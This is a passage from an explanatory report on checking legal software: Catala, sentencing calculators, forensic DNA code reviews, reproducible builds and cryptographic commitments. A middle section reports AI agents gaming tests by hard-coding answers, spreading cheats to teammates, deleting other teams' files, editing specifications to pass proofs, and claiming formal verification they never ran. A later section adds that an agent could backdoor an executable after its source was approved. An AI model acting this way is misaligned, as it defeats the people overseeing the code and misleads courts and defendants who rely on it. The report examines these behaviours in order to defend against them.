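The correct formula for the reduction was *G* + (*S* − *J* − *G*)/3, which equals *S*/3 − (*J* − 2*G*)/3. Since *J* is never less than 2*G*, the reduction can never exceed *S*/3. This argument covers every prisoner in the state, whatever the length of the sentence. The department's formula left out *J*, which gives *S*/3 + 2*G*/3. That exceeds the *S*/3 limit for anyone who earned even one day off while in jail, and a solver could have found an example immediately.

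The specification is too weak to use by itself, however. A program that made every prisoner serve the full term would satisfy it. A better specification would define the exact reduction, but somebody would have to define it correctly. If the department's staff had used their faulty formula as the specification, a checker would have proved the program correct and the prisoners would still have left early.

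### Catala, a language for rules with exceptions

Lawyers are in the best position to notice a wrong specification, but few can read one written in ordinary code. One obstacle is that statutes and programs usually put rules in a different order. A statute usually states a general rule and adds the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later, whereas a programmer normally has to test for the exceptions first. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language that keeps the statute's order. A lawyer and a programmer write the program together, placing each piece of code directly below the paragraph of law it implements.

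Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, explain the main idea with an invented income tax. In simplified notation, its rules are:

```
rate = 20%
    exception, if income <= $10,000:  rate = 10%
    exception, if children >= 3:      rate = 15%
```

A family with three children and an income of $9,000 meets both exceptions. In most languages, the program would silently apply whichever exception the programmer put first. A Catala program stops and reports a conflict. Somebody then has to find out which exception takes priority in law and add that to the code. The program also stops if no rule covers a case.

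A program called a compiler must translate a Catala program into an ordinary programming language before a computer can run it, and an error in the translation could change the law's meaning. Merigoux and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof that the central step of the translation preserves the meaning. While writing the proof, they discovered that their original theorem was false and had to prove a different one. The proof does not cover every feature of the language. They also checked that the working compiler matched the proved version by comparing the two side by side.

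Catala's best-known success is the discovery of an error in how OpenFisca calculated French family benefits. OpenFisca is the open-source code behind a benefits simulator that the state sponsors for the public. It applied an income cap to one-child families in France's overseas territories, although the Social Security Code exempts them, and was corrected after the researchers reported the error. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) places the error instead in the production software of the Caisse d'Allocations Familiales, the agency that pays the benefits, but the original paper does not support this. Its abstract mentions a bug in "the official implementation", but its case study locates the bug in OpenFisca. The paper does not show that the agency paid any family the wrong amount.

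Merigoux and colleagues had compared their program with the simulator on some test cases and found no difference. They turned to the source code because the simulator could not handle a child in the care of social services, and only then noticed the missing exemption. A larger and better-chosen set of cases might have revealed it sooner.

Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to generate such cases automatically. It first runs a Catala program on an arbitrary set of facts and records the conditions that determined the result, such as "income is at most $10,000". It then reverses one condition and uses a solver to find facts that fit the new list. Those facts become the next test. The tool repeats this until it has followed every possible path through the code or run out of time. On a Catala version of the French housing benefits (19,655 lines, including the text of the law), it produced 186,390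 tests in under seven hours of computing time.

The tool can detect crashes, conflicts and gaps without help, but it can't detect an ordinary-looking amount that differs from what the law requires. Lawyers would have to work out the right answers or select the cases worth checking. Because the tool takes its conditions from the code, nothing directs it to test an exception that the programmer forgot. If a program lacked the overseas exemption, for example, the tool would not necessarily generate a test case with a one-child family overseas. Tests generated from the Catala version, which contains the exemption, would probably include one. An agency could compare two sentencing calculators in the same way, by generating the cases from one and running them on both.

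A proof can also settle a narrow question that would otherwise take many tests. Ten years after 29 February 2016 could be 28 February or 1 March 2026, and a statute may not specify which. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes a Catala feature that tries to prove that the choice doesn't affect the program's result. If the proof succeeds, nobody needs to choose, but if the choice does affect the result, a lawyer has to make it, since a single day could determine whether an old conviction still counts.

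Criminal records are also difficult to handle because they are lists, which can have any length. A proof that works for three convictions may not work for 30. Researchers are still improving how solvers handle lists. *DueList* (2026) presents one method and tests it on problems that include French rules on family benefits, housing benefits and inheritance, taken from existing Catala programs.

### When AI writes the code and the proof

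Proofs about programs have traditionally required specialists. Language models can now write both code and proofs, and a small checking program can decide whether a proof is valid, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Heydari and Leowald give an example from mathematics. In 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-checked proofs. Models have become much stronger since then.

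In the latest proofs for legal software, Han and colleagues compared AI-written tax functions with reference versions. Each function calculated one line of a form. A proof about a complete sentencing calculator would have to connect many such functions, and someone would first have to write the reference version.

For law in general, Heydari and Leowald propose that a language model translate legal texts into an extended form of Catala and that a checker accept or reject the result. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. This figure does not measure whether the code followed the tax law.

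The checker would look for gaps, conflicts, operations on the wrong kind of object, and breaches of any constraints that people had added. If a program passes, its answers are guaranteed to follow from the formalised rules. Heydari and Leowald also say the checker verifies the translation itself, but the checks they list cannot do that. If a model mistakenly wrote "$150,000 or more" in the fraud table, the program would still have an answer for every loss and no conflicting rules, so it would pass unless somebody had added the right threshold as a constraint.

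Sometimes the law does not determine which specification is right. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) gives an example from an American tax break for people who sell their home. A man has lived in his own house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and they sell the house a year later because her job has moved. A couple can normally exclude up to $500,000 of profit from tax if both have lived in the home for two years. People who have to move early get a reduced limit, based on "whichever is applicable" of two earlier provisions. On one reading, this couple can exclude up to $500,000. On the other, their limit is $375,000, because the husband gets his full $250,000 and the wife gets half of hers.

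With GPT-5's help, the researchers wrote both readings as logical rules, and their program identified the facts on which the readings conflict. It could do so only because a legal scholar, Sarah Lawsky, had already noticed the second reading. A regulation has since adopted the lower figure. Without it, two programs with valid proofs could have given the couple limits $125,000 apart.

Models also fill gaps in legal texts without flagging them. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on translating clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic, so that a solver could determine whether a given statement followed from them. One clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, one must assume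 that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause does not establish. The models often added assumptions of this kind, and faulty translation was the main obstacle to using the solver. Even with translations by the most successful model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver gave the expected answer in only 74.5% of cases.

People also find it hard to decide which assumptions are legitimate. The study's two annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly about whether a clause contained enough to support the statement.

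Wang and colleagues also found that all five models sometimes presented a conclusion as supported by formal reasoning when they had not run the solver and its actual answer was different. An agency buying software with a proof attached should therefore obtain the proof file and run the checker on it, rather than accept a model's statement that the program is verified.

Someone who knows the law still has to read the specification, and mistakes in it can be easy to miss. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 French law students a short introduction to Catala and showed them code for part of the same American tax break, with one "less than or equal to" sign changed to "greater than or equal to". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of those seven spotted the error. The students had no programming experience and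 did not know American tax law, so specialists should do better. Still, the result is a reason to test a specification with concrete cases as well as read it.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model that is trying to make a program pass its tests may find a shortcut. The man with six kilograms of cocaine and two criminal history points has a guideline range of 108–135 months. This code gets his case right:

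```
if drug == "cocaine" and kilograms == 6 and history_points == 2:
    return (108, 135)
```

The program contains none of the guidelines' rules. A held-out case would reveal this, and so would a relational test that changes six kilograms to seven, which should leave the range the same.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model in Bae's study of Korean company rules. The test counts several kinds of misconduct, including tampering with the scoring and deleting another team's files to free up space, so the percentages don't measure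 how often a model would hard-code the answer to a sentencing case. They are still a reason to ask which model wrote a program.

Instructions and other agents also affect how often AI agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

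These results are directly relevant to an agency that has a team of AI agents write its software. When the agency rejects a hard-coded answer, it should also remove the code from any shared folder where other agents can read it. It should tell the agents that it will use test cases they cannot see to decide whether to accept the program.

An agent may also be able to cheat formal verification by changing what it has to prove. Washington's faulty formula breaks a limit of *S*/3, but an agent with permission to edit the specification could raise the limit to *S* and then supply a valid proof. The people responsible for the legal rule should control the specification, and the agents that write the code should not be able to change it.

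### When AI writes the assurance

Agencies often pay an outside firm to review their software, and the firm may also use AI. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review the computer system behind its targeted compliance framework, which automatically penalises people on welfare who do not meet requirements such as attending appointments. In its 2025 report, Deloitte criticised the system's defects and the lack of clear links between its rules and the legislation.

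Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then found that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. According to the corrected report, the model had helped assess whether the system's code could be matched to its requirements. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed.

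The false references do not prove that the technical findings were wrong. Rudge could expose the references because anyone can search for a book or an article. But to check whether GPT-4o had matched the code to the right requirements, an outsider would have needed the code, the requirements and a record of the comparison. Test cases and proof files are better evidence than a written assurance because other people can rerun them.

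*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department confirmed it would bring back some of the framework's most severe penalties. It had begun suspending penalties more than two years earlier because of errors in the IT system and failures to implement social security policy. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions. The department could answer part of that objection by publishing the cases it had used to test the corrected system, with the legally correct outcome and the system's result for each.

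## What reading the source code can and cannot show

With the source code, outsiders can look for rules that no published test case has reached. Suppose a sentencing calculator contained these lines:

```
if offence == "drugs" and district == "Nevada":
    level = level + 1
```

A tester in New York could run thousands of cases and never see the extra level, but a lawyer reading the code would probably notice the word "Nevada" and ask which guideline it came from.

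But *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Disclosure may be unnecessary because engineers can design a program to come with proof of what it does, even if the code stays secret. The reasons it may be insufficient come from systems as different as tax audits, search engines and visa lotteries. How strongly those reasons apply depends greatly on whether the system is a rule program, a risk score or a deciding model.

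### The objections to disclosure

Most people cannot read code, and even experts often misjudge what a program will do, so a defendant would need help with any program. In a short rule program, each line should correspond to a provision of the sentencing guidelines, so a lawyer and a programmer can go through the two together. The code of a risk score may be just as short, perhaps a sum of a few weighted answers, but they could not tell from reading it whether the weights are right. If a model makes the decision, they would learn nothing about sentencing from the code that runs it.

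A rule program's source code contains the decision rule, but with machine learning the rule comes from the data, and the source code shows only the method that extracted it. An agency that uses a risk score can partly make up for this by publishing the score's weights and, if privacy allows, the data. If a model containing billions of numbers makes the decisions, publishing those numbers would not give anyone a rule to read.

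A program's behaviour also depends on software that its authors did not write. A sentencing calculator might contain this line:

```
age_of_conviction = years_between(sentence_date, offence_date)
```

The function `years_between` probably comes from a library, a collection of ready-made code, and this line doesn't show how it treats 29 February. Kroll and colleagues warn that the same line can behave very differently with another version of a library. An expert therefore needs the libraries and their version numbers as well as the agency's own code. This applies to all three kinds of software, but a rule program that does simple arithmetic needs few libraries.

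Disclosure can also help people cheat. If a tax office published the signs that trigger an audit, evaders would avoid them. The risk of cheating is a poor reason to hide a guideline calculator, since a defendant can't change past convictions after reading the code. It is a stronger reason to hide a risk score that relies on a questionnaire, because people could learn which answers to give. If a model makes the decision, someone who knew its instructions might word a court document to sway it.

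The code people are given to read may not be the code the agency used in their case. An expert can check a rule program by rerunning it on the facts of the case, and a different answer would show that something was wrong. A matching answer is weaker evidence, because two versions of a program can agree on one case. The same check works for most risk scores, but it may fail for a model that makes the decision itself, because its answers can vary on the same facts.

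Source code reveals even less about how a decision was made when the program uses random numbers. The US government chooses some immigrants by lottery, and an official could run a fair lottery program repeatedly until a friend won. Guideline calculators and finished risk scores have no need for random numbers, but language models used to make decisions often generate text partly at random.

Software also changes, so disclosed code may be out of date by the time anyone has read it. Sentencing calculators change on known dates, and an agency can publish each version. But Simpson and colleagues found that models that make the decisions themselves can change without notice.

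The last objection applies equally to rule programs. People who check only their own cases have no reason to report mistakes in their favour, as with Washington's early releases, and they cannot see patterns that appear only across many cases. Both limits are reasons to let people other than the defendant read the code.

Most of these objections are therefore weak against a short rule program. They also rest on the assumption that the reader only reads the code, whereas Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend combining methods. Code that compares a drug weight with a list of thresholds treats 6 kilograms of cocaine and 14 kilograms alike, as the guidelines do. Once a reader has established this, one test can cover every weight between the same two thresholds. Without the code, the tester would have to guess where the program's behaviour changes.

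### Three programs that experts examined

Sentencing calculators offer little evidence of how well experts find mistakes by reading code, but forensic software offers more because defendants have spent years trying to inspect it.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. It produced a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed to the mixture divided by their probability if he did not. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that he contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, reports that the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017 and refused for more than five years to let defence experts review it. A federal judge ordered the office to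 hand over the code in a 2016 gun case. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the order at first barred the experts from discussing what they had seen. The judge later lifted the restriction, and ProPublica published the code.

The experts found a function that nobody had disclosed. FST normally compared DNA at 15 places on the genome. The function dropped a place from the calculation if the frequencies of the variants found there in the evidence added up to 97% or more in any of four population groups. The office appears to have added it in June 2011, two months after the launch, without telling the state commission that had approved the program.

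Matthews and colleagues then ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the office's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixtures, it changed the strength category of 36 results, for example from "strong" to "moderate" support. In 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed, it made five results point towards the wrong person and stopped about as many from doing so. The researchers found no sign that the office had meant to harm defendants. Their tests show that the function could change the evidence against someone, but don't identify a real case in which it changed the verdict.

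People disagree about whether reading the code uncovered the problem. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, report that the defence experts first noticed it when they reran a sample from a pen and got a different ratio from the one in the validation study. They traced the difference to the function only afterwards. But the experts could run the program only because the court had forced the office to release it. A comment above the function also described in plain English what it did, so a reader could have found it without rerunning the sample.

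The New Jersey Supreme Court examined the Alcotest, a machine that estimates a driver's blood alcohol from breath, at greater length in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al.* (2008), in which twenty drivers challenged its results. The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to disclose the source code, so a retired judge heard four months of evidence without it and found the machine reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court gave the drivers a chance to have the code analysed. The two sides couldn't agree on an independent software firm, so each hired its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and the judge heard ten more days of testimony.

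The review found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program puts more data into a part of its memory than the space can hold. If a driver's first two breath samples disagreed too much, the officer took a third, and the overflow could then make the machine report the wrong final figure. The machine still printed the individual measurements correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the result from them in every pending case with three samples. Without those measurements, finding the error would not have been enough to correct the results.

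Other disputes were about science, and reading the code could not settle them. Both sides could see that the Alcotest gave more weight to later parts of a breath and adjusted its readings as a sensor aged. The drivers argued that this inflated the results, but the court accepted the state's scientific evidence for both methods. It upheld the machine as generally reliable, required each printed report to show the software version, and told the state to give notice of future revisions. Defendants also challenged New Jersey's replacement machine, the Alcotest 9510, and the court's *Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* records that a judge had to examine it.

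The evidence from STRmix, another program for DNA mixtures, is less favourable to code review. Nathaniel Adams, who had also inspected FST, examined the STRmix code under protective orders in federal cases, according to the *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021). Buckleton and colleagues, who work on STRmix, count 14 faults found after its release, none of them through code review or a court case. Users or developers noticed three because of odd results and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate values separately.

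The best-known fault was discovered in December 2014, when a laboratory in Queensland noticed that two ways of calculating the same person's ratio gave slightly different answers. The laboratory issued new statements with changed figures in 23 cases. In 37 others the reported figure stayed the same, partly because Australian laboratories do not report figures above 100 billion. STRmix (2016) estimated that the fault could raise or lower a ratio by about a factor of ten.

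Buckleton and colleagues have an interest in this argument, since they sell a program whose code defendants want to see. Few outsiders had read that code, and those who did worked under legal restrictions, so it isn't surprising that others found the faults first. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* also includes at least one mistake that is easier to find by reading the code than by testing it. Some versions set the starting value for their random numbers by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and one o'clock the hour is zero, so the product was zero and every calculation started from the same value. A laboratory that ran its tests during the day would not have noticed.

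The same list shows that an inspection can become outdated. In the 2.3 series, the programmers corrected a fault involving very large numbers, but they accidentally brought it back in version 2.4 while making the code more efficient. It remained until version 2.7.0. An expert who had approved version 2.3 would not have known that the fault had returned.

### Mistakes in code that anyone could read

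Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. Heartbleed, a security flaw in encryption software used across the internet, is the usual example. A common programming error let outsiders read parts of a computer's memory that should have been private. The error passed the project's review and went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code. Kroll and colleagues add that the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it.

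Forensic software has smaller examples. Lab Retriever, an open-source DNA program, set a 5% minimum on its estimate of the probability that part of a person's DNA would fail to show up. Buckleton's team found this with the simplest test they could think of, a sample from one person. They found a more serious fault in EuroForMix, also open-source, by comparing it with STRmix. For one person whose DNA was in a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about 60 billion billion in favour of that person's DNA being present. EuroForMix gave about 1/56, which was evidence against it. The team could not find the mistake in the code even after being directed to the right section, and EuroForMix's developer had to explain it.

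DNA software models uncertain physical processes, and no statute gives the correct likelihood ratio. A benefits or sentencing calculator is easier to check because its reader can compare the code with the law. Merigoux and colleagues did this with OpenFisca, the French benefits simulator, and found a missing exemption that their test cases had not revealed. This one success doesn't show how many mistakes other readers have missed, but it is reason enough not to let Buckleton's experience with DNA software settle how useful it is to read the code of programs that apply legal rules.

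### Who must be able to check

All of these discoveries required experts, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that citizens must be able to verify the essential steps of an election reliably and without special technical knowledge. The case concerned voting computers that some districts had used in the 2005 federal election, which stored votes only electronically.

The court based this on three principles in the constitution. In a democracy, voters hand power to parliament and must be able to check that the transfer is genuine. In a republic, elections are the common concern of all citizens, who must be able to monitor them. Under the rule of law, people must be able to see what state bodies do. The court also worried that a single software error could affect every machine at once.

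In the court's view, official testing could not make up for the citizen's inability to check. Publishing the source code would not make a "major contribution" either, because only specialists could evaluate it, and they would do so long before anyone voted. The court suggested a paper record that each voter could see before casting the vote and that officials could recount later. It did not consider the error a reason to repeat the vote, so the election result stood.

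This standard would also rule out relying solely on the mathematical proofs that Kroll and colleagues recommend. The proofs might convince an oversight body, but most voters could not evaluate them.

The Federal Constitutional Court was interpreting election law, and there are good reasons not to apply its ruling directly to sentencing. Because ballots are secret, nobody can trace a particular person's vote through to the result. A defendant receives an individual result and can challenge it with a lawyer's help, first at a hearing and then on appeal. But the argument that citizens should be able to see what the state does applies beyond elections, and a mistake in a sentencing calculator can also affect everyone who depends on it.

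A guideline calculator could meet much of the German standard fairly easily by printing a worksheet that shows every step, which can serve the purpose of the paper ballot. The man with the cocaine flat can then follow each change to his offence level and look up the final level in the public table without knowing anything about computers. He may well need a lawyer to tell him whether the flat counts as drug premises or whether an old conviction still matters, but he would need the same help with the paper guidelines, so they too would fail a standard that ruled out relying on legal expertise.

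A defendant could check a risk score only if it were simple enough to work out by hand, and even then could check the arithmetic but not the statistics behind it. If a model made the decision itself, the defendant could not check it, because the model's written reasons may not describe how it reached the answer.

A worksheet still shows only how the calculator handled one person's case. If the calculator added a level only in Nevada, a defendant in New York would find nothing wrong with his worksheet. Someone has to read the code on behalf of everybody, and that takes time and expertise.

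### When AI wrote the code

Language models can produce code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

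| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, so Washington's faulty formula for release dates would have looked like a success by this measure for about ten years.

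This was one company with unusually generous access to AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

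A sentencing commission maintains far less code than these companies, so it could require a person to read every change, provided the changes stay small. When the fraud thresholds change, a reviewer should see a few new numbers beside the old ones. If a language model rewrites the whole calculator to make that change, the reviewer has to check the whole program again.

When AI writes code, there is also no programmer to explain it. EuroForMix's developer could tell Buckleton's team what had gone wrong, and investigators in Washington could question the people involved in the faulty formula. A language model asked why it wrote a line may give a plausible reason unrelated to the original choice. Human programmers also forget, and they have often left by the time anyone asks.

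For many mistakes, the author's intention doesn't matter. If the guideline adds two levels and the code adds four, the code is wrong. Intention matters more when the law is unclear, because a reviewer needs to know whether somebody chose a reading or never noticed the alternative. Before *Pulsifer*, an "and" in the code for the safety valve could have been a deliberate choice or an oversight. An agency can preserve much of this information by keeping the instructions it gave the model, recording disputed interpretations in the specification, and naming the official who accepted the code, whom a defendant's lawyer could then question.

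A program usually depends on libraries that neither the agency nor its model wrote, and volunteers maintain many of them. Choi (2025) notes in *Tainted Source Code* that open-source developers have long escaped liability for the harm their software causes. He argues that courts should treat donated code much as they treat donated food or blood, where donors can be liable even though they gave the product away, although legislatures have limited that liability. Such a rule could give contributors a stronger reason to check their work, or discourage some from contributing, but it would not correct a sentencing range that faulty code had already gotten wrong.

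AI can also make code easier to inspect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand code changes or guide their review of them. A defence expert could ask a model to match each line of a calculator to a paragraph of the guidelines and list the lines without a match. The list would include the extra level for Nevada. The expert could then confirm the fault by running one case in Nevada and one in New York.

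If the model reports no faults, the expert has no such easy check. The model may have misread a provision in the same way as the one that wrote the program, as Kimi and GLM did when they formalised the rule on unfair contract terms. Using a different model reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The expert may also be unable to use the best tools. A court order like the first one in the FST case, which barred experts from sharing the code, could stop the expert from sending it to an AI company's servers. The expert would then have to use a model that runs on their own computers, or persuade the judge to change the order.

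## Linking a decision to its program and giving reasons for it

If an expert finds no fault in a sentencing calculator's source code, that helps the defendant only if the court ran a program built from that code. In many parts of the United States, voting software must be certified before polling places can use it, but Kroll and colleagues note that officials have often used updated, uncertified versions because they wanted new features or corrections. A sentencing calculator could also differ from its published code by accident, if the sentencing commission fixes an urgent fault and forgets to update the code on its website.

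### From published code to the running program

People assign version numbers, so two different files can have the same number if a programmer changes a line and forgets to raise it. A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is calculated from the file itself. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing "+ 2" to "+ 4" in the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the commission publishes a fingerprint for each release, a defence expert can check in seconds that she has an exact copy.

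But in many programming languages, a compiler translates the source code that people read into a separate executable file that the computer runs, and the two files have different fingerprints. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that most people who use open-source software download the executable, so they can't be sure that it came from the code that others have audited.

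A reproducible build solves this problem. The expert translates the published source code herself, with the same compiler and settings, and should get an executable that matches the commission's bit for bit. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. *Kettle* (2026) mentions, for example, compilers that insert the current time and tools that record a folder's location on the programmer's computer. The commission can remove most of these differences in advance, for instance by always using the release date as the time.

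The expert also has to know what to rebuild. If a sentence from 2026 is appealed in 2031, she might have the old executable but no record of which compiler produced it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) therefore calls a program "verifiable" only if its published files let an outsider work out the source version and the build environment. A commission could meet this standard by storing both with every release.

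These checks are harder for a web application such as Maryland's, because lawyers never receive the executable. The server could print the approved fingerprint on a worksheet while running different code. Somebody independent would have to inspect the server, or the lawyer would have to rerun the case on a copy she trusts.

### Thompson's compiler

Even a perfect rebuild depends on the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack with three steps:

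1. He changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have noticed this.
2. The compiler was itself a program that needed translating, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated a new copy of itself, it inserted both changes.
3. He translated the altered compiler once, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source code.

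From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but every new login program still accepted the secret password. If the commission and the expert both used such a compiler, their executables would match, but both would be compromised.

*No Snake Oil* (2026) mentions an early countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The tester uses an unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler's executable.

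This attack threatens a court's records more than its calculations, because a lawyer can find two extra offence levels by checking the guidelines by hand, while a secret password can go unnoticed because nobody else thinks to try it. Thompson also warned that any program that handles other programs could carry out the attack. An AI agent that both writes the source code and produces the executable could do so by altering the executable after people have approved the source. The agency should therefore build the approved code on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

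### Recording and replaying a case

To replay a case, the expert needs every input that could affect the result, including easily overlooked ones such as the date. If a program reads the computer's clock to choose between the old federal fraud table and the one from November 2026, replaying an October case in December can give the wrong answer, even with the same code and recorded facts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) lists seven monetary tables that changed at once, so a worksheet needs to record which edition of the manual the program applied.

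Kroll and colleagues recommend treating everything a program takes from its surroundings as a recorded input. For programs that make random choices, such as the American visa lottery, they suggest using a seed, a starting number from which the program derives all its other random numbers. Anyone with the seed can replay the draw. Choosing the seed in a public ceremony prevents officials from repeating the draw until they get the winners they want.

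If the replay gives a different range, either the court used a different program or the record is incomplete. A matching range is weaker evidence, so the expert should also compare every intermediate step. A language model that decides cases itself is much harder to replay, because someone must have kept the exact model, its settings and any random seed.

The agency could also alter the record after a complaint. Giving the defendant a copy on the day of the hearing is a simple protection against this.

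### Proving that an agency followed a secret rule

An agency sometimes has a good reason to keep a rule secret, as a tax office does with the signs that prompt an audit. But a taxpayer may suspect that an official picked her and then wrote a rule to fit. Kroll and colleagues show how the office could disprove this without revealing the rule.

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose the office will audit any business whose travel costs exceed 30% of its sales. Before anyone files a return, the office combines the file containing this rule with a long random number and publishes a fingerprint of the two together. The random number prevents outsiders from finding the rule by fingerprinting likely guesses. The office can later reveal the file and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the published fingerprint. It can't swap in a different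 rule, because that would change the fingerprint.

When the taxpayer's return arrives, the office makes one commitment to her data and another to its decision. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look the same to a colour-blind inspector. The inspector hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours tells him each time whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers convince the inspector that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red. Proofs about programs instead use equations that describe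 the computation's steps.

The taxpayer now has good evidence that the office fixed its rule before seeing her return and that its decision follows from that rule. If the same commitment appears in everyone's case, she also knows that the office used one rule for all of them. The office could also prove that the rule ignores, say, a person's gender. If she sues, a court can order the office to open the envelopes, and if the office can't, the court can assume that the contents are unfavorable to the office.

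She still doesn't know the rule, so she can't argue that 30% is an unreasonable threshold or that the statute forbids it. The proof also doesn't show that the data the office sealed is correct. To check that, she would need the office to open the envelope containing her data so she could compare it with her return.

A consistently applied mistake would also pass. Washington's prison department could have committed to its faulty release-date formula in 2003 and supplied a valid proof for every prisoner it let out early.

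A defendant facing a guideline calculation should get more than a proof, since the rules are public and he needs to see how the program applied them. The proofs would be more useful to outsiders. A journalist could use them to check that thousands of guideline ranges followed from the recorded facts without seeing anyone's medical history or family details.

### An execution trace for the man with the flat

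Citron wanted every system to keep an execution trace, a step-by-step record of each case. Here is a shortened trace for the man who stored six kilograms of cocaine in his flat. The dates and details of his earlier sentences are invented. The paragraph number for drug premises follows the U.S. Sentencing Commission's November 2026 renumbering.

```
release 2026.11.1     manual: 1 Nov 2026     sentencing: 3 Dec 2026

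 1  convicted under 21 U.S.C. 841       Appendix A           use §2D1.1
 2  prior sentence: 30 days, 2019       §4A1.1(c)            +1 = 1 point
 3  prior sentence: 45 days, 2022       §4A1.1(c)            +1 = 2 points
 4  2 criminal history points           Ch. 5, Part A        Category II
 5  cocaine: 6 kg                       §2D1.1(c)            level 30
 6  weapon: no                          §2D1.1(b)(1)         +0 = 30
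 7  drug premises: yes (judge)          §2D1.1(b)(11)        +2 = 32
 8  safety valve: 5 of 5 conditions     §2D1.1(b), §5C1.2    -2 = 30
 9  accepted responsibility: no         §3E1.1               -0 = 30
10  level 30, Category II               Ch. 5, Part A        108-135 months
```

Lines 6 and 9 do not change the level, but they show that the program checked those rules. If the man had pleaded guilty, his lawyer could see from line 9 that someone had entered the wrong answer. If the trace listed only the rules that changed the level, she would have to notice that a rule was missing.

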